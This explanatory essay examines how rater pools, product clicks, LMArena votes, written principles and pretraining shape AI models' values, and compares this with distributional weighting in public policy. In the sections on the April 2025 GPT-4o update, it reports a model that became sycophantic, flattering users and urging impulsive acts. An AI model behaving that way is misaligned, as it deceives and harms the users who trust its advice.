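| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 43% | 41% |

Men and women differed by no more than two points on assertiveness, emotion regulation or empathy.

These averages could hide larger disagreements. Suppose women choose the empathetic action in 80% of family dilemmas and 20% of work dilemmas, while men do the reverse. If the two kinds of dilemma are equally common, both groups average 50%, even though they differ by 60 points on each kind. A stronger test would compare the groups on each dilemma, but that is hard with only ten judgments per dilemma.

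Most of the raters were also American or English, and the comparison leaves out politics and ethnicity. The results don't necessarily conflict with HUMAINE's, because people of different ages could agree on whether to confront a colleague but differ on how they want a chatbot to talk about it.

### Training models on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both claims with the same raters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five prompts with a model's responses and rated every response from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, and the responses came from a small chatbot without safety filters so that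 raters would see some objectionable ones.

The groups rated the responses differently. Ali and colleagues report the gaps as percentages from an ordinal regression, a method that normally measures differences in odds. On that reading, the last column shows what each gap would mean if the comparison group had a 50% chance of giving a high rating:

| Raters | Compared with | Quality rated | Reported gap | Chance of a high rating |
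|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 | Younger raters | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower | 37% |

Politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings, and gender made none to ratings of emotional awareness.

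The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of the same model on each group's ratings. They took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, to check that the results didn't depend on one model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Those trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between White and Black raters' models was 0.046. Ali and colleagues describe these gaps as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. All three were statistically significant and held across the seven models. Training on one group's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change emotional awareness, and training on its emotional awareness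 ratings did not noticeably change toxicity.

This is good evidence that training can carry group differences into a model. It does not show that some groups give better feedback, although the researchers describe the higher scores as improvements. Black raters found more emotional awareness in the responses than White raters did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. They may have judged emotional awareness differently from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' backgrounds may have shaped their judgments too.

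Raters within each group also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. A rater's group is therefore a poor predictor of how they will rate a response.

The 0.035 gap for gender may be larger than a developer would normally see, because the prompts were all about gender and the study compared an all-female pool with an all-male one. If the effect is proportional, raising women's share of the ratings from 50% to 70% would lower toxicity by only about 0.007.

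### How the pool compares with technical choices

Several technical decisions changed toxicity by more than the gender of the raters did. The table shows how much lower toxicity was with the first option in each pair:

| First option | Second option | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from women | Ratings from men | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale | Two-point scale | 0.044 |
| Keep every rating | Take the majority rating | 0.084 |
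| DPO | GRPO | 0.139 |
| Keep every rating | Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.203 |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and scores each against the rest. For that comparison, the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

The gain from keeping every rating may partly reflect having more data, because each method leaves a different amount. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so a rule that keeps only unanimous ratings discards most of the data and would be expected to perform poorly.

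However, the amount of data can't fully explain these results. Averaging the ratings and picking one rater's number at random both leave one number per response, but averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 compared with an untrained model, while random picking reduced it by 0.146. Keeping every rating did only slightly better than averaging, at 0.242. Averaging seems to help because it preserves some information about raters who disagreed. If two raters find a response harmless and one finds it very toxic, a majority vote records it as harmless, while the average moves towards the third rater's score.

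Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices matter more than demographics. But how a developer handles disagreement partly determines whose ratings count, because a majority vote can leave an outvoted minority with no influence. Making the pool more diverse may have little effect until the developer changes how it combines the ratings.

### The shift in OpenAI's early models

The best-known evidence that human feedback can move a model towards particular groups is from 2023 and concerns models that are now several generations old. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew polls to nine models. They compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the answers of 60 groups of Americans:

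match = 1 − (smallest average move that turns one set of answers into the other ÷ largest possible move)

If a question has four ordered answers, two answers can be at most three steps apart. When everyone in a group says "a great deal" and the model always picks the next answer, "a fair amount", the match is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

The base model davinci, which had only learned to predict text, matched poorer Americans best. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version trained with human feedback, matched richer Americans best. Liberals and people with more education also moved up the ranking of best-matched groups.

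| Model | Developer | Match with incomes under $30,000 | Match with incomes of $100,000 or more | Lead of the richer group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | OpenAI | 0.801 | 0.777 | −0.024 |
| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI | 0.716 | 0.710 | −0.006 |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | 0.758 | 0.764 | +0.006 |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI | 0.692 | 0.708 | +0.016 |
| j1-grande (base) | AI21 Labs | 0.825 | 0.794 | −0.031 |
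| j1-grande-v2-beta | AI21 Labs | 0.813 | 0.790 | −0.023 |

Santurkar and colleagues note a resemblance between InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young graduates, and the people whose opinions OpenAI's models reflect. But they also warn that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated outputs for its commercial models, so the resemblance cannot establish that raters passed on their opinions.

There are further reasons for doubt. Text-davinci-003 matched both income groups worse than davinci did. It ended up matching the richer group better because that group's match fell by 0.069, while the poorer group's fell by 0.109. Human feedback also had little effect on the order of the income groups at AI21 Labs, although that company's base model may already have had some tuning.

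Part of the reversal could come from training a model to give one answer where people disagree. Text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% probability to a single answer, whereas people in any group are divided. Suppose 60% of rich people and 50% of poor people answer yes to a question. A model that says yes 55% of the time matches both groups at 0.95. If training pushes the same model to say yes every time, its match falls to 0.60 with the rich and 0.50 with the poor, even though no rater has changed their mind.

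Few of the contractors who gave a nationality were American, so the pool was hardly a sample of rich American liberals. OpenAI's staff, who wrote the instructions and screened the contractors, could also have moved the model toward that group's views.

The same difficulty arises with age. None of the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey was over 64, and the feedback-trained models matched Americans aged 65 and over poorly. But the base models, which had not been trained on any rater's feedback, also matched them poorly. A shortage of older raters therefore can't have caused the poor match, though it may have kept feedback training from correcting it.

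### Do newer models favour the same groups?

Newer research still finds that models match some groups better than others, but it has not isolated the raters' role. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) had reward models score every possible answer to Santurkar and colleagues' questions, then compared the scores with different groups' opinions. Each group's rank, from best matched to worst, was similar across all the reward models.

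That consistency could mean that different rater pools have similar tastes, that reward models share training data, or that they start from language models trained on much the same web pages. Comparing a trained model with its own base version, as *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) does for survey opinions, holds the web pages constant. But it can't separate the effect of the raters from the effects of their instructions or the training method.

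*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models tend to reflect Western and left-leaning opinions, with less variety than people show. It also cautions that many claims about how representative models are come from tests on a narrow range of groups.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found the same lack of variety in 25 recent models. When their human raters were evenly split on a dilemma, a single model recommended the same action more than 91% of the time on average. The researchers also took one answer from each of ten models from different families. On average, at least 83% of those answers agreed, compared with about 62% if each answer had been decided by a coin flip.

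If the companies' rater pools differ a lot, this convergence suggests that the differences have little effect on everyday advice. But the companies don't publish who their raters are, so the pools could be similar.

### The largest group and the worst fit

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgments with those of people from many countries who had rated how offensive online comments were. Men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group of raters, with 169 people, but in most comparisons their judgments were the least similar to the models'.

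The method starts with cases where a model gives a comment a rating that none of the comment's human raters gave. The researchers measured how far those ratings departed from the usual pattern and used the measurements to build a model profile they call a *ghost annotator*. They then compared it with similar profiles of the human raters and selected the quarter of raters closest to the model. If closeness were unrelated to background, about 25% of every group would be in that quarter.

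When Lai and colleagues built the models' profiles from three other datasets, about 21% to 22% of the young African men were in the closest quarter. That is about 36 men instead of the expected 42, a fairly small shortfall. Among women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, 28% to 29% were in the closest quarter.

The pattern was much less stable when the profiles came from the same dataset as the raters:

| Model | Young sub-Saharan African men in the closest quarter |
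|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% |

With Llama 3.1 8B, the young African men were slightly *more* likely than average to be close to the model.

Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more raters from a group won't be enough to make models fit that group. Their experiment can't show this, because none of the four models learned from these raters, so the group's size in the dataset couldn't affect them. To test the conclusion, someone would have to train a model on the ratings, increase the African men's share, and see whether the fit improved.

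The researchers suspect the cause is pre-training on web pages with too few African perspectives. This is plausible, and it would limit what a new rater pool can achieve. But all four models were later trained to follow instructions, and that training could also be responsible.

### Did raters teach ChatGPT to say "delve"?

ChatGPT became known for overusing certain words, especially "delve". In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote that the word was a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. A popular explanation for the overuse is that "delve" is common in Nigerian English, and that Nigerian raters rewarded answers that sounded natural to them.

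A weak preference could produce this effect. Suppose raters choose an answer with "delve" over an otherwise identical one 55% of the time. If β, which sets how strongly fine-tuning favors high-scoring answers, is 10, the odds of using the word rise by a factor of (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^10, or about 7.4. A model that used "delve" in 1% of its answers would then use it in about 7%.

Some evidence suggests that human feedback contributes to the overuse of certain words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), tests on Meta's Llama models were consistent with this explanation, but the people who judged the text may have reacted to "delve" differently from the other overused words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) listed 32 words and found in an experiment that human evaluators favoured text with such words.

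Neither result shows that the raters' variety of English was the reason. *Word Overuse* leaves open whether demographics or the task itself explains the preference. People who skim unfamiliar text quickly may treat a formal word as a sign of quality, wherever they come from. The evaluators' age may also explain it, since young people tend to like AI-generated text more.

Public information about OpenAI's raters gives the Nigerian explanation little support. None of the InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality was Nigerian, though many never gave one. The African workers in *Time*'s investigation were Kenyans who labelled text for a filter. OpenAI could have hired Nigerian raters for later models, but it has disclosed nothing about those models' raters.

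*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) objects that the popular story about "delve" assumes a cause and treats Nigerian English as a contaminant. Nigerians used the word long before chatbots did, and it isn't an error just because it annoys American readers. This is a fair criticism of how people tell the story, but it doesn't settle whether the raters' English affected the model.

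An experiment could settle whether raters prefer "delve" because of the English they speak or because they skim. Raters in Nigeria, India, Britain and the United States would compare answers that differ only in whether they use "delve" or a plainer word, and some raters would have plenty of time while others were rushed. If the preference comes from the raters' English, it should vary by country even when nobody is rushed, whereas a preference caused by skimming should grow in every country as time runs short.

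## Who counts when feedback comes from users or from AI models?

Besides hiring raters, developers collect ratings from users of their products, votes from visitors to public comparison websites, and judgments from AI models. Users and visitors aren't hired, so their influence depends on how much they use a service and how often they rate or vote. When an AI model judges, influence shifts to the people who write its instructions and the people whose text it learned from.

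### Ratings inside products

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer. A developer can turn the clicks into a reward signal for training. It can also run an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users a new version of the model, and release that version if they seem to prefer it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has used clicks in both ways.

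A group's share of the ratings depends on how many users it has, how much they use the product, and how often they rate it:

share of ratings = (users × conversations per user × share of conversations rated) ÷ (the same product summed over all groups)

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. A hundred of them have 20 conversations a week and rate 5% of them, producing 100 ratings a week. The other 900 have two conversations a week and rate 1%, producing 18. The heavy users are 10% of users but supply 85% of the ratings, and the average heavy user has 50 times the weight of the average light user. People who tried the chatbot and gave up have no weight, although their complaints might be the most useful.

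The best public data on chatbot users cover ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 30% of internet users in high-income countries used it every week, according to OpenAI figures cited in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. About 10% of the world's adults did, so people in rich countries had roughly three times their proportional share of users. That ratio is probably falling, since Epoch AI finds that growth increasingly comes from outside the United States.

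OpenAI's report *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. They are a little under a fifth of the world's adults, so their share of messages is about 2.5 times their share of the population. American elections, by contrast, lean towards older people. The gap between men and women in ChatGPT use has largely closed. People with typically feminine names rose from about a fifth of users just after ChatGPT's launch to slightly over half by mid-2025.

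There is less evidence on personal income. Paying subscribers can usually send more messages, which probably gives richer users more chances to rate responses. All these figures count users or messages, and the people who rate responses could be a quite different group.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

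OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and decides how much each one counts. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1.0:

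| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The flattering answer wins once user ratings have more than 44% of the weight. Users like the same answers in both rows, and only the developer's choice of weights differs.

Users also influenced the decision to release the update, through A/B tests suggesting that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. It then shifted influence from users to staff by promising to give testers' judgment more weight and to block future launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

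The episode is only moderately good evidence about the buttons, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback more generally.

A more representative set of users might not have helped much. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and many of them probably enjoy praise, whatever their age or country. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice can also click thumbs-up long before their savings run out. Their family, who may bear much of the harm, don't get to rate the answer.

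### Votes on LMArena

On LMArena, a public website, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The company that now runs it shortened the name to Arena in January 2026 and reported more than 5 million monthly users that month.

The votes produce a public leaderboard, which developers want to top because journalists and customers read it. Developers can also test unreleased models under code names. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, they may submit several versions of a model and see the scores privately. Voters can therefore influence which version a company releases even if nobody trains on their votes.

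Some developers have used this option heavily. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta in one month before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many versions also rewards luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Arena now marks such a score as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after the release, which should remove most of this advantage.

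Votes can also enter training directly, because Arena shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models. Its 2024 *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered them up to 20% of the votes. Arena itself has since trained an image model on 5 million votes.

When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is good evidence that a model can learn what Arena's voters like, but not that it gets better for anyone else. The researchers also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters shared about 30%. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their complaint about unequal access still seems reasonable.

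### Who votes?

LMArena doesn't pay the people who vote on its site. The company argues that this makes votes more sincere, and that the site attracts experts no labelling company could hire. Not paying also means that voters are people with spare time and an interest in comparing chatbots.

*Search Arena* (2025) gives the locations of 11,650 people who used a branch of the site for models that search the web:

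| Country | Share of users | Share of world population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.7% | 4.2% | 4.5 |
| Russia | 9.9% | 1.8% | 5.5 |
| Germany | 5.9% | 1.0% | 5.9 |
| China | 5.5% | 17.2% | 0.32 |

India wasn't in the top four, so its ratio was at most about 0.3. The locations come from internet addresses, and some people in China probably used software that made them appear to be elsewhere. English accounted for 56% of the prompts.

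Arena lets people vote as often as they like. There are no good public figures on how evenly its votes are spread across voters, but *3D Arena* (2025) reports them for a separate site where people compare computer-generated 3D objects. Half of its 8,096 users cast eight votes or fewer, and 3.7% cast more than 50. *3D Arena* interprets this as broad participation rather than dominance by a few "super voters". But those 300 or so people must have cast at least 12% of the votes and, based on the published figures, could have cast up to two thirds.

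Arena's scoring method corrects for how often each model appears in a comparison. That keeps popular models from gaining an unfair advantage, but the method doesn't correct for the mix of voters.

A government can give an underrepresented group more weight by building its own site to collect that group's votes. France built compar:IA, which has collected more than 250,000 votes on conversations in French, according to *compar:IA* (2026). The data are free to use, but French speakers gain influence only if developers train on them.

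### What voters and raters reward

Arena voters and paid raters reward different things. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find out what the raters in a dataset prefer without guessing in advance. For each pair of answers, they convert both into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, breaks the difference down into a few recurring features, and a language model describes each feature in words. Finally, the researchers estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when both answers have the same length.

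| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 points |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Anthropic's early raters | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
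| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 points |

In the Reddit data, which come from upvotes on comments, users favored jokes and informal language, while Anthropic's raters and PRISM's participants rated them lower. A developer who mixes these datasets is training on contradictory judgments, and the larger dataset will tend to outweigh the others.

Arena's voters write their own prompts, so a refusal denies them something they asked for, whereas a paid rater has no use for the answer. Voters may therefore mark down refusals without being unusually reckless people. If someone asks for help harassing an ex-partner, only the person asking gets a vote.

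Movva and colleagues show that this preference carries over into a reward model. The model they trained on Arena votes chose the right answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they reversed up to 1,000 votes that most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests. The correction seems sensible, but the researchers made it by replacing the voters' judgment with their own.

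With the same correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Arena itself has added a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account, as it announced in 2026.

These estimates are correlations, and some are easy to misread. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Few of those raters were hostile to environmentalism, and the more likely reason is that the prompts were unrelated to the subject. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to score answers lower for mentioning sustainability.

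### How an AI model judges outputs

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and Chalkidis reports that developers increasingly use judgments from AI models. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, *Constitutional AI*, in 2022. The comparison stage works like this:

1. The model being trained writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A judging model reads the prompt, both answers and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer.
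3. The judging model gives a probability for each choice, such as 80% for A and 20% for B.
4. The developer trains a reward model on these probabilities, much as if 80% of raters had chosen A, and then continues as in RLHF.

In the original version, Anthropic drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, so each principle had about a sixteenth of the weight. If three of the 16 had covered the same subject, that subject would have had almost a fifth of the weight. Human raters still judged how helpful the answers were.

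AI feedback can also dilute human comparisons. If a developer adds a million AI judgments to 50,000 human ones and counts them equally, the human judgments make up less than 5% of the total. This reduces the influence of the raters and of anyone who shares their tastes.

The people who write the principles gain much of that influence, but the judging model has to interpret them. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle whether a blunt medical prognosis is harmful. The model's answer depends on the text and feedback it learned from, so the people who produced that material gain influence too.

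### Who writes the principles?

Anthropic calls its principles for Claude a *constitution*. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was the main author of the version published in January 2026, and Joe Carlsmith and several other colleagues contributed. They asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. Claude uses the document to write and rank some of its own training examples.

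OpenAI's staff write a similar document, the *Model Spec*, and have revised it several times since 2024, partly after consulting the public. OpenAI describes it as the starting point for a model's behaviour and says user ratings help teach the model how to apply it. The *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, so a written principle has little effect if other training signals outweigh it.

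Even Anthropic's early pool of about 115 raters was larger than the group that writes a typical set of principles. Chalkidis objects that companies often leave unclear who chose a model's goals, and that developers make these choices for the company without much thought.

There is still a reasonable case for written principles. The public can read and criticise a published principle, which it can't do with a million unexplained clicks. Authors can also protect people who never vote or rate, such as the ex-partner in the harassment example. But readers who object can't outvote the authors or see how the judging model applies the text.

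### Values inherited from pre-training

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it has biases before it is trained on any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

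The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based models favoured words about *communion*, such as "friends" and "relationships". The underlying language models showed the same split before any fine-tuning, which is strong evidence that the split began in pre-training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical comparisons to see whether feedback would remove the difference. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. With about 100,000, the gap between Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared. But models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both, and another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method preserves more of the original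 language model, which may explain the remaining gap.

Large developers may have less of a problem, since some have collected over a million comparisons. But Christian and colleagues trained only small models, and the gap between the original Llama and Gemma models tends to grow with size. One-word answers are also a narrow test of values.

When a model inherits values from its pre-training text, the preferences of the people who wrote that text count, though many of them don't know that a developer used it, as Ziems and colleagues point out. Their contributions may range from nothing, for someone who has never posted online, to thousands of pages, for someone who has posted for 20 years. Developers' preferences also count, because developers decide which text to keep. But the study doesn't identify whose writing made Llama lean towards freedom.

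Inheritance from base models could help explain an odd result in *Reward Model Perspectives*. The seven reward models studied best matched the opinions of Americans from the South and those with less formal education, although the best-documented rater pools consist mostly of graduates. The base model davinci likewise matched poorer Americans best. But the measurement method could also be responsible. When a model spreads its scores over many answers, the method favours groups whose members disagree with each other.

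Developers probably can't fix such a mismatch with a simple instruction. *Reward Model Perspectives* found no evidence that describing a group in the prompt moved the reward models away from their existing biases. To give that group more weight, a developer would probably have to change the comparisons or start from a different language model.

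## Can the weights be changed, and what does that cost?

Correcting a channel's weights requires a target population. Statistical methods can't determine which population is right, so somebody has to be entitled to choose it. People in India made up a third of the raters in Meta's Community Alignment dataset. Weighting the dataset's five countries by population would roughly double that share, while weighting the raters to match American adults would reduce it almost to zero.

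Elections have a settled procedure for changing the weights. A legislature decides who may vote and can fine eligible voters who don't, as Australia's does. In markets, a government can give some people's gains more weight when it spends public money, and donors can do the same with their own money. For an AI model, the developer chooses whose preferences to train it to match, usually without giving raters or users a formal say.

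### Weighting benefits by income

Governments often compare projects by adding up what people would be willing to pay for the benefits. Rich people can pay more, so a plain total favours projects that rich people use. *Distributional weights* correct for this by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a number that depends on income:

weight = (average income ÷ own income)^η

The exponent η describes how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. When η is 1, a pound counts double for someone with half the average income and half for someone with twice the average. Distributional weights therefore fall as income rises, unlike the Negishi weights, which rise with wealth.

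Suppose a council can build a bypass or start a bus service, each for £8 million. The average income is £40,000. Drivers who earn £80,000 would pay £12 million for the bypass, and passengers who earn £20,000 would pay £7 million for the buses. Taxpayers with average incomes cover the cost, so it stays at £8 million whatever the exponent.

| Exponent η | Weight for drivers | Weighted benefit of the bypass | Weight for passengers | Weighted benefit of the buses |
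|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1 | £12.0 million | 1 | £7.0 million |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | £8.5 million | 1.41 | £9.9 million |
| 1 | 0.50 | £6.0 million | 2.00 | £14.0 million |
| 1.4 | 0.38 | £4.5 million | 2.64 | £18.5 million |

Without weights, only the bypass is worth its cost. Weights with an exponent of 1 or more reverse the decision, so that only the buses are worth their cost. The 2022 edition of the British government's appraisal guidance suggested 1.3 and American guidance from 2023 suggested 1.4, so choosing between them would make no difference here.

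Economists who dislike the weights can fairly reply that the passengers value the buses at £7 million, so the council could make them better off by giving them the £8 million in cash. At an exponent of 1.4, the buses would pass the test even if the passengers valued them at only £3.1 million. Weights can therefore justify a project even when taxes and benefits could help poor people more cheaply. The reply is much weaker if no cash transfer is on offer, as is usually true for a council with a transport budget. Taxes and benefits also have economic costs, because they reduce how much people work.

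It can also be hard to find out who gains and who loses. If a new bus route raises rents along it, landlords get part of the benefit that the calculation credits to their tenants. A rule on factory emissions may cost shareholders, workers or customers, depending on how firms respond.

Officials can also correct for income twice by mistake. If they already value an hour saved, or a life, at the same amount for everyone, they have removed the effect of income on willingness to pay. Applying weights to those figures would overstate the gains to poor people.

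### Weights in British and American guidance

British departments have to follow *The Green Book*, the UK government's guidance on appraisal. The government published a new edition in February 2026 and withdrew the earlier ones. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new edition more strongly encourages officials to use distributional weighting where relevant.

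But the weights alone don't determine which projects go ahead. Webster (2026) explains in *The Green Book 2026* that distributional effects are one part of a broader judgment about value for money, alongside risks and benefits that nobody can price. The new edition also rejects choosing projects purely by their ratio of benefits to costs. A minister can therefore build the bypass even if the buses do better on the weighted figures. Webster adds that the edition contains no major new guidance on distributional analysis.

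In the United States, Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to analyse proposed regulations. In *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) assess a November 2023 revision of the circular that added distributional weights as an option. They point out problems with the models and data that agencies would need.

The revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rescinded it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates the rescission to January, probably because a presidential order of 31 January directed OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies should describe who gains and who loses, but separately from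 the main calculation and without weights.

CPAC, an American conservative campaign group, objected that the weights were subjective. Choosing the exponent that sets them involves judgment, though researchers can estimate it from how people save and take risks. But an unweighted total also involves judgment, because it treats an extra dollar as worth the same to a billionaire and a cleaner. An agency could publish both totals so readers can see whether the choice matters.

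### Promising to buy a vaccine before it exists

Weights in public appraisal affect only what governments do. To change what private firms make, somebody has to add money on behalf of people who can't pay. Ben, in the earlier example, would pay only 0.2 for a cure that costs 1 to develop. If a donor promises to pay another 0.9 once the cure exists, a firm can make a profit. The donor pays nothing if every attempt fails.

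In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Kremer, Levin and Snyder describe the scheme in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Firms competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose for 73 poorer countries. Each firm's share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much of the projected need, 200 million doses a year, it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year, which earned each 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as a bonus on early sales.

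Without the link to supply, a monopolist with a small factory could have slowly collected the whole fund while never making enough vaccine. The advance promise also addressed the *hold-up problem*. Once a firm has built its factory, buyers can push for a price that barely covers the cost of each dose. A firm that expects this will build too small a factory, or none.

Nearly half of the children in the eligible countries had received the vaccine by 2018. Gavi, the international partnership that ran the scheme, reports that coverage in the countries it supports had reached 49% a year later, just above the world average of 48%. The US government was paying $137 a dose at the time, while Gavi paid $2.90.

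Kremer and colleagues estimate that the pneumococcal vaccine saved about 700,000 lives, but some of those children would have received it without the advance commitment. To estimate the commitment's effect, they compared the rollout with that of rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Poor countries caught up with the world's average coverage almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

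This is encouraging, but it compares only two vaccines, and supply or demand could have differed for other reasons. The three economists also helped to design the scheme. More importantly, suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their promise. The results therefore suggest that a commitment can get firms to build factories sooner, but they are much weaker evidence that it can start research on a disease that no firm is working on.

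Donors probably also paid more than they had to, since both firms stayed when the price fell to $2.90. Kremer and colleagues defend the generous price on the grounds that failing to get a vaccine does far more harm than overpaying for it. On their assumptions, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse.

Money for vaccines doesn't guarantee that children get them. India, by far the largest eligible country, did not start using the pneumococcal vaccine until 2017. Stop Pneumonia's *Pneumococcal Vaccine Scorecard* (2025) estimates that 90% coverage could save another 120,000 children in 20 countries. Eleven of those countries are fragile or affected by conflict, and four, including China and Egypt, had not introduced the vaccine.

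Kremer and colleagues expect politics to lead donors to favour products that are nearly ready. A firm with a vaccine in trials has more reason to lobby for a commitment than a laboratory with an early idea for a malaria vaccine. Politicians also prefer successes that arrive before they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suggest announcing commitments for nearly finished and early-stage products together.

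### Choosing raters by lottery

An AI developer can change its weights more cheaply than a vaccine donor can, because it controls how much each comparison counts in training. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow a method from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers select members by *sortition*, or lottery. Their version works like this:

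1. The developer sets quotas from the target population, such as the share of the panel that should be over 65.
2. A computer designs a lottery over panels that meet every quota. It makes the lowest chance that any rater has of being picked as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
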